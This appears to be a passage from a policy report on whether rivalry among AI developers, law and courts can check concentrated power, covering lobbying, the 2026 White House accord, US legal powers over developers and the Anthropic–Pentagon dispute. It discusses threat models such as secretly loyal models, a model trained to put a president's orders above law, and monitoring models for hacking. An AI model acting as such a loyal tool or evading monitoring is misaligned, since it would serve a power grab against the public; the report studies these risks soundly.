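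But a joint refusal to sell could also stop a takeover. In the invented case of the president who wants to buy an obedient security force, all three developers bid because each expects a rival to win the contract if it doesn't. If they had promised one another not to sell systems that put a leader's orders above the law, none of them would have faced that pressure. Antitrust law could be an obstacle here too, since courts sometimes treat a joint refusal to sell as an illegal boycott. A law banning such systems would be safer than a promise among developers, provided the president couldn't suspend it.

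Political coordination is the easiest kind to do legally. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers. AI developers can likewise lobby together for rules that suit them, without an antitrust waiver. But they have not always wanted the same rules. Amodei wrote in August that, six months earlier, most of the industry was still pushing for the federal government to override state AI laws, while Anthropic had supported California's law on frontier models. Because of these disagreements, legislators hear more than one account of what a rule would do. They would hear fewer if the companies settled their differences before lobbying.

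## Can AI companies capture the government that should restrain them?

Companies that compete for customers can still want the same things from a government. Capture means getting a public body to serve the firms it should restrain, and it can weaken competition as a check. A regulator that serves the whole industry won't restrain any developer, and one that serves only the leading developer may also help that developer drive out its rivals.

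### Why rivals can be political allies

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it. A government can subsidize companies, support their prices, hold back substitutes for their products and keep out newcomers. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since it was created in 1938. He also found that the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railroads, and looser where farmers owned more trucks.

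Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few companies can often defeat millions of people politically. Everyone in a group benefits from a political victory whether or not they helped to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. In a small group, one member may gain enough from winning to make paying for the whole campaign worthwhile.

Suppose a safety rule would cost AI developers $10 billion a year and save the public $13 billion in damage, and a $100 million campaign could stop it. A developer that would bear 9% of the cost would save $900 million a year if the campaign succeeded, so it would gladly pay for the whole campaign itself. The public has more at stake in total, but only $100 for each of 130 million households, and no single household's letter or donation is likely to change the outcome.

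Now suppose one developer already does the tests that the rule requires, and expects to gain $1 billion in sales if its rivals have to do them too. It has a reason to pay for a campaign in favor of the rule, which gives the public a rich ally. Rivalry therefore protects the public from developers' political influence only where the developers' interests conflict, however fiercely they compete for customers.

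### Where the companies disagree

Anthropic is on one side of most public disputes between AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes mandatory outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, and notes that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures.

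Leading the Future, on the other side, is a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna among the network's main donors. The network argues that regulation entrenches the leading companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

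| Policy question | Where the companies stand | Divided or aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Anthropic wants a law; OpenAI's president funds a group that campaigns against AI regulation | Divided |
| Open-weight models | Nvidia and Amazon publish some models' weights; Anthropic publishes none and wants rules for those who do | Divided |
| Chip exports to China | Anthropic wants tighter controls; Nvidia wants to sell | Divided |
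| State AI laws | Anthropic has supported several; Leading the Future wants to override them | Divided |
| Power and permits for data centers | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all want more power and faster permits | Aligned |
| Government use of AI | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all want agencies to buy more of it, faster | Aligned |
| Training on copyrighted works | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all defend it as lawful | Aligned |

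The shared positions come mostly from advice the three companies sent the White House in March 2025, though Anthropic made its case on copyright in court. The companies do disagree, but their divisions could change. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules in September 2026, even though Brockman funds Leading the Future. Meta was the best-known American defender of open-weight models until it kept its 2026 model closed.

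Of the interests AI developers share, government purchasing matters most to whether competition can check power. In the invented case of the president who orders an obedient security force, all three sellers gain from loose rules on what he may buy. Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee fully autonomous weapons, and he would ban their use inside the country. But other developers have little commercial reason to support these limits, which would reduce their sales without winning them any customers.

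### Lobbying and the midterms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million. Google and Microsoft stayed at their usual levels of around $6.5 million and $5 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times article.

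These are small sums for such large companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $3.53 million in revenue in about half an hour, so it could spend far more if a bill seriously threatened it. The totals also don't show what the companies wanted, because lobbying reports list the subjects and bills a company discussed with officials but not which side it took.

Campaign money shows the split more clearly. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, describes this as a small group drowning out the public. But the donors disagreed about regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.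 According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), Leading the Future and its allies were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million, according to Gage's figures, which are based on federal election records up to November 6. Groups that favor stricter rules spent $44.4 million, and groups that favor lighter ones spent $27.9 million. The total is lower than the $180 million mainly because it counts what super PACs spent on particular races, not everything donors gave. The figures show that a wealthy industry does not always outspend its critics, especially when one of its leading companies helps to fund them.

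*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms, while pro-safety groups did well. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest bet of the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two groups that want stricter rules opposed 11 candidates between them, all of whom lost.

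However, Democrats won by wide margins that day, so a group's record depended heavily on which party's candidates it had backed. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but people can care about an issue that doesn't change their vote.

Local ballot measures on data centers are better evidence, because people were voting on the issue itself, and the industry lost 40 of 41. The companies agree on this question, so voters stopped them without help from a rival developer. Olson's argument may explain why. People who live near a planned data center are a fairly small group, and they can see what they stand to lose in noise, water and electricity bills. A chief executive's unmonitored use of an unreleased model could do far more harm, but there is no similar group to organize against it.

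Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely after the election. He reported the next morning that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats. They would still need a few Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and then President Trump's signature.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", his new official term for AI, with the leaders of six companies. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

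The accord asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they hack other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

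The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord creates no legal duty and no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. When a reporter asked why anyone should trust them to do so, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people," according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

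The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations over time. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, saw it as a way to start that process, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". But David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as the finished job, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Others see an industry writing its own rules to avoid stricter ones. On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set binding standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report serious incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected,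 which was enough to block the request. He said the bill gave the board too much authority and that he was working on another one with senators from both parties. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies about to sell shares to the public would put safety ahead of their share price.

The closest precedent partly supports each reading. Seven AI companies made voluntary promises to President Biden in July 2023, and eight more did so that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A month later Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, so the promises led to a binding rule. But Congress never made that requirement law, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.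 Every company in the 2026 accord except xAI had also made the 2023 promises.

The accord would probably do little to expose an attempt to take control. The auditors report to the company's own board, not to the government, the public or rival developers. Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, so each can choose the directors who receive the auditors' findings. The outside audits still help, because an auditor who knows about a secretly loyal model is one more person who might speak up.

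### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics of stricter rules fear a different kind of capture, in which the leading developer writes rules that its competitors can't afford to follow. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), technology adviser Eric Miller argues that only companies as rich as Anthropic could pay for independent testing, that a ten-person start-up couldn't handle the paperwork, and that limits on open-weight models would push customers toward paid services like Anthropic's. Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026).

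Amodei replies, as he did about a slowdown, that his proposals are meant to burden the leading companies most. Many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set amount, or apply only to the most advanced models. California's law, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Suppose testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company that takes in $250 million. A revenue-based exemption like California's would spare the smaller company. But the testing that Amodei proposed in June depends on compute, so it would cover a young company with few customers that was training a frontier model. Such a company might become another check on the leaders. However, it would already have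 had to raise perhaps $2 billion to train the model, and $50 million would add only 2.5% to that. The cost of testing is therefore a small barrier compared with the cost of chips.

Another advantage of tying the rule to compute is that it could cover models that developers never release, if inspectors could find out about the training runs. Under Warner's bill, a developer that never released its best model would not have to show it to the board.

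The critics have a stronger case on open-weight models and export controls. Stigler expected companies to seek protection from substitutes and newcomers. Restrictions on open-weight models would limit a substitute for Anthropic's models, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so both policies help Anthropic whatever its reasons for supporting them. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models. But even with exemptions for small companies, a government that blocked an open-weight model for being too good at hacking could deprive defenders of a strong model that no leading developer can switch off.

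Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has strict food rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. If the rules closed ten of them, it would make little difference to the city. But with only three developers at the frontier, losing even one would matter, so a legislator should ask how each rule would affect the second and third developers as well as start-ups.

Amodei would limit the power to block models to the four dangers he lists, with protections against political favoritism. Without such limits, a president could use a safety law to punish a developer that refused his orders.

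## Can one government command every AI developer in its territory?

Suppose a US president wants to stop an opposition party from using AI. If he has to persuade each company separately, a party that Anthropic turns away can still go to OpenAI, Google, xAI or Meta. But all five companies are American, so if the law lets him order them to cut the party off, he can send the same order to all five, and the party can't switch to another American developer.

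If a government could command every AI developer in its territory, control of AI would be more concentrated than a count of companies suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95% of American businesses' spending on model APIs, which makes that market about as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal-sized developers. If all developers under one government count as one, that number falls to 1.1 at most. Computing power is a little more spread out. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%, which is equivalent to about 1.7 governments with equal shares.

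These figures exaggerate the problem because they are based on the assumption that a government can make its companies do anything. American law does not give the government that much power. Its power depends heavily on whether it wants to obtain a model, obtain information, forbid a release or have a new model trained.

| American power | What it could make a developer do | Who can contest it | Known use on AI |
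|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | Serve the government before other customers | The developer | A Pentagon threat in February 2026 |
| Information demands under the same act | Report training runs and safety tests | The developer | Biden's reporting rule, 2024 |
| Emergency economic powers | Stop dealing with foreign customers or investors | The developer or the foreign party | A proposed rule on cloud customers, 2024 |
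| Export controls | Deny foreigners access to a model | The developer, on narrow grounds | Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| Surveillance orders | Hand over users' data and keep quiet about it | The developer, often in secret | Warrants for chat records; intelligence orders are secret |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Keep quiet about an invention in a patent application | The applicant | None known |
| Taking of property | Give up a copy of a model in return for payment | The developer | None known |

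### Obtaining a model

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense, ahead of a company's other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. This wording appears in the Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a December rule on energy orders. If the army wanted more use of Claude than Anthropic had capacity to provide, a priority order would put the army ahead of Anthropic's other customers, who would get slower service or none. The army would pay for what it used.

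The Pentagon has placed priority orders under the Defense Production Act for decades, at one time about 300,000 a year, so its power to go ahead of other customers for an existing product is well established, but its power to make a company change the product is not. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that it has never sold a model without safeguards, and that its ban on certain uses is one of its regular terms. The government could answer that Commerce may direct a company to accept an order anyway. No court has decided who is right. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers an ultimatum in which the Pentagon raised the act with Anthropic. The Pentagon then labeled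 the company a supply-chain risk instead of using the act.

Executives have strong reasons to comply with an order before contesting it. Anyone who willfully refuses a valid order risks a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for these companies, but also up to a year in prison. Obeying carries very little risk, because the act protects companies from damages for complying with an order even if a court later finds it invalid.

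Presidents have also interpreted "national defense" broadly. In October 2026 Trump used the act to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a bill that would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it would restrain presidents only modestly, since they declare national emergencies themselves.

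Most of the act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from September 30 as part of a stopgap funding bill, which became law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. When the act lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though existing ones continued, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A lapse therefore limits a president, but probably not for long, since the act has been renewed at least 53 times since 1950, by the count of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

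The government might prefer to take a copy of a model's weights and run it on its own computers. The Fifth Amendment allows it to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, but the president still needs a law that authorizes the taking. The Defense Production Act once authorized such takings, but Congress let that part expire in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take over factories that refuse certain military orders, but nobody has tried to apply it to software.

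Compensation would be hard to calculate, because the developer would keep its own copy but lose its secrecy. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the developer could probably claim some compensation. But payment wouldn't undo the political damage if the other copy went to someone planning a coup.

### Obtaining information

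The government can also use the Defense Production Act to ask companies about their industrial capacity. The Biden administration used this power to make developers report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Critics doubted that a law about production capacity covered tests of a model's dangers. No court settled the question before Trump revoked Biden's order.

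Trump's own arrangement is voluntary. According to the consultancy EY, several developers agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, examine models before release. An executive order of June 2 extended the idea, and JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a framework in which developers provide their most powerful models to the government 30 days before public release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how even a draft that disclaimed any mandatory authority collapsed in May after a few last-minute calls. Developers can legally refuse to take part, and those with something to hide probably would.

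Surveillance law gives the government much firmer authority to obtain information about a developer's users. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a secret court can order a company to help the government watch a foreign power or its suspected agents, and to keep the surveillance secret. The FBI can also demand some customer and billing records from communications companies through a national security letter, which does not require a judge's approval and usually forbids the company to disclose it.

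These laws don't permit a president to spy on his opponents, but secrecy makes abuse harder to catch. An opposition leader has little reason to switch AI suppliers if she doesn't know that her current one is passing her questions to the government. She would also struggle to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers and journalists couldn't sue because they hadn't shown that the government was likely to intercept their calls.

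A company can object on its users' behalf. Yahoo did so in 2007, when the US government demanded data without individual warrants under a temporary surveillance law. The government sought fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo complied in May 2008 after losing in a secret court. It lost its appeal that August. Yahoo's role did not become public until 2013. If all the AI developers were fighting the same demand in secret, none of them could tell customers that a rival had given in.

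### Forbidding a release

Export controls have already taken an American frontier model off the market. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that the June 2026 controls on Claude Fable 5 came in such a letter. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, not just foreigners, probably because it couldn't check millions of users' nationalities in one evening.

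Ten days earlier, Trump's executive order had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of models. *The Captured Exception*, in the newsletter Harmonious Discourse, contrasts that promise with the sudden action against a single company. The contrast is fair, and it shows that the lack of a licensing law is limited protection, because an official with no general power to approve models may still find a narrower power to stop one.

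A developer would have some arguments against such a letter. In 2009, Commerce treated remote computing as a service outside the export rules, so it is debatable whether a foreigner who types questions into a website is receiving an export. But Congress exempted export control decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so the developer would have to show that the department had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. The legal question remains open because Anthropic's dispute ended with new safeguards instead of a ruling.

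The Commerce Department generally does not apply export controls to technology that anyone can already obtain freely, so it would be hard to use them against open-weight models after release. The controls also don't cover a model that a company offers only to Americans.

The president's emergency economic powers are broad but are directed at foreign threats. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, he can declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. He could bar an American developer from serving customers in a hostile country, or freeze a foreign investor's shares in the company. He might argue that those shares also give foreigners an interest in the company's models, but that argument would be quite strained.

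The act also exempts "informational materials" such as films and news, which is partly why two federal courts blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok in 2020. A developer could claim the same exemption for its models' answers, but nobody knows whether it would win.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention in a patent application secret if publishing it would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. An inventor can appeal to the Commerce secretary and claim compensation, but can face two years in prison for telling anyone about the invention. The government could use such an order to stop a developer from publishing a new training method, but only if the developer had applied for a patent on it. Developers keep many of their best methods as trade secrets instead.

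The First Amendment limits all of these powers, though judges haven't decided how far it covers AI models. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that requiring export licenses for encryption code unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. Trained parameters are also further from ordinary speech than code is, since no person writes or reads them.

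### Ordering a new model

The most useful demand a would-be dictator could make of a developer is to train a model to put the president's orders above the law, but this demand also has the weakest legal basis. The government could argue that training is a service and that the Defense Production Act covers services. The developer would answer that it has never offered this kind of training.

The closest precedent is Apple's dispute with the FBI in 2016. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would help investigators break into a dead terrorist's iPhone. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders to support their other decisions. Apple refused, arguing that the act gave judges no such power and that making its engineers write code was compelled speech. The FBI withdrew its request after someone else unlocked the phone, so the higher courts never ruled. A magistrate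 judge in New York had meanwhile rejected a similar request about another phone.

A company's researchers could also obstruct an order by resigning. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders, so the government can command Anthropic but can't make its researchers stay. Resignations would matter a lot in 2026, because people still supervise most of the work. If AI could train its successors without people, a company could carry out the order even after all its researchers had left.

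### Same-day orders and slow courts

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, so he relied on his general powers as president. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, weakest when he defies its will, and uncertain in between. A president issuing a priority order for an ordinary AI service would start from the strongest position, because Congress has authorized such orders. An order to surrender every frontier model without statutory authority would closely resemble Truman's seizure.

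The Court took 55 days to stop Truman, which was fast. Other disputes give a rough idea of how long a developer might wait.

| Dispute | When the order took effect | How it ended | Time from order to ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | The same night | Truman lost in the Supreme Court | 55 days |
| Pentagon Papers, 1971 | The same day | The newspapers won in the Supreme Court | 15 days |
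| Yahoo's user data, 2007–08 | After about six months | Yahoo lost in a secret appeals court | About 9 months |
| Apple's iPhone software, 2016 | Never | The FBI withdrew | 41 days |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025–26 | Within days | Trump lost in the Supreme Court | About a year |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | The same evening | Anthropic added safeguards | 19 days |

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if a company asks for one and shows that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. But the judge has to know about the government's order, and judges are often cautious when officials say that national security is at stake.

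A slow ruling does the least damage when the order is easy to reverse. A model that has been offline for a month can be restored. But if officials copy a model's weights or a million users' conversations, a court can later order them to delete the copies but can't make them forget what they learned. Apple was able to hold out against the FBI because the FBI needed its engineers to do weeks of new work. Courts are therefore better able to stop the training of a new model than to undo a quick handover of data.

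Congress is usually slower still. It can vote to repeal a power or to end an emergency the president has declared, but he can veto either, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but without majorities that large. Letting a temporary law expire is easier because it requires no vote.

A president could also disobey a ruling. The marshals who enforce federal courts' orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If a president did disobey, a developer's lawyers could do little, and the outcome would depend on whether the developer's staff, other officials and the army sided with the court or the president.

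### China and the European Union

Chinese developers have much less protection from their government. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. A company that read "in accordance with the law" as a limit would need an independent court to enforce it, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum has argued that foreigners make too much of the article, since the state could pressure companies without it.

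The government's treatment of Ant Group supports Daum's view. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company's $34 billion share sale two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them. They didn't need the intelligence law to do this. Chinese rules from 2023 also require developers to pass a security assessment before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion, so blocking a release is an ordinary regulatory power. Segal writes that companies' interests don't always match the state's, but that the party is clearly in command. Competition among Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba gives people in China a choice of products but almost no protection from the government.

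By contrast, the European Union has clear powers over models but few powers to use them itself. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce serious risks, and have the model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The act doesn't let the Commission take a model for its own use or order a developer to train one.

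Most of the strongest developers are also outside the EU. If Anthropic disobeyed, the Commission could fine it and keep its models out of Europe, but couldn't switch off its computers in America. National governments in Europe keep their own defense and intelligence powers, which apply to companies such as France's Mistral. No single European authority can yet command every developer.

### Who a foreign rival protects

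Developers in several countries can restore the check only if they are out of the first government's reach. An office or data center abroad is not enough. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google is American, and an order to Google reaches its subsidiary. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company has to produce data it controls even if the data is stored in Ireland. An independent foreign developer would need its own owners, staff, models and chips outside the United States, and American export rules give the US government influence over most of the chips.

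Among the developers near the frontier, only the Chinese ones come close to meeting that standard. They would be a serious obstacle to an American president who had taken over every American developer and wanted to dominate other countries, because China could use its own models to defend its networks and run its army.

An American whose president had cancelled an election would gain much less from a strong foreign rival such as China. The Chinese government has no duty to her and might even welcome a deal with the president. The rivalry could also have helped him take control, as in the 80,000 Hours scenario where fear of China persuades Washington to put all American AI under one council.

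Open-weight models are the main exception. An American newspaper that has already downloaded the Chinese model Kimi can use it to search leaked files or repair its servers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off remotely. The president could try to ban Kimi under his emergency powers, though the exemption for informational materials might hinder a ban. The newspaper would also have to consider whether the Chinese government had tampered with the model.

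People in other countries gain the most from having AI developers under rival governments. When the June letter cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, Canadians lost an American model that their own government had no power to restore, but they could still use Chinese models. If Beijing had cut off access to those instead, Canadians could have switched to American ones. This works as long as the United States and China don't act together, and they seldom do.

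Washington also has a reason for restraint. Segal warns that if it politicizes its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners could mistrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. Some middle powers hope to avoid depending on that technology by building their own AI, but Segal doubts they could ever catch up if frontier models stay enormously expensive and AI begins to improve itself quickly.

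## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept new terms for military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. The dispute is the clearest real-world test so far of whether having rivals helps a developer resist a government.

### From supplier to supply-chain risk

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes these facts as undisputed. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. But its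 terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets without a person deciding to.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency can buy records of people's movements from data brokers. Analyzing the records of millions of people would take a huge staff, but AI could do it cheaply.

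The Pentagon believed a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

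Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies like the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's ban could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of its contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic runs Claude on their computers. If they had followed the ban literally, Anthropic could have lost access to those computers. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority to issue such a ban. The formal letter that arrived on March 4 was much narrower, applying only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according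 to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). That same morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

The Pentagon already had other suppliers because it had awarded OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Late on February 27, hours after Trump's order, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* notes that OpenAI's two main conditions covered the same subjects as Anthropic's.

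However, the contract text in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows "all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI also lists three "red lines", which *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes as bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it rules out less than Anthropic's ban did.

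OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. OpenAI says this will let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no such controls, and Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude or enforce its limits technically. OpenAI accepted a weaker contract but may therefore be better able to notice a violation.

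Altman soon admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that the terms prohibit domestic surveillance of people in the United States, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

Google and xAI have said much less about their terms. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in the week of the ultimatum. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it reportedly agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly discourages domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over military decisions.

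OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply-chain risk. OpenAI (2026) says it also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it gave OpenAI. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same two limits as Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over its deal with the Pentagon. In the California case, 38 people working in AI filed a brief warning that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. But none of the three rival companies refused to supply the Pentagon.

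In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which sent the company to two different courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
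|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| What the Pentagon can exclude a company from | National security systems | Information technology that the department or its contractors use |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
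| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

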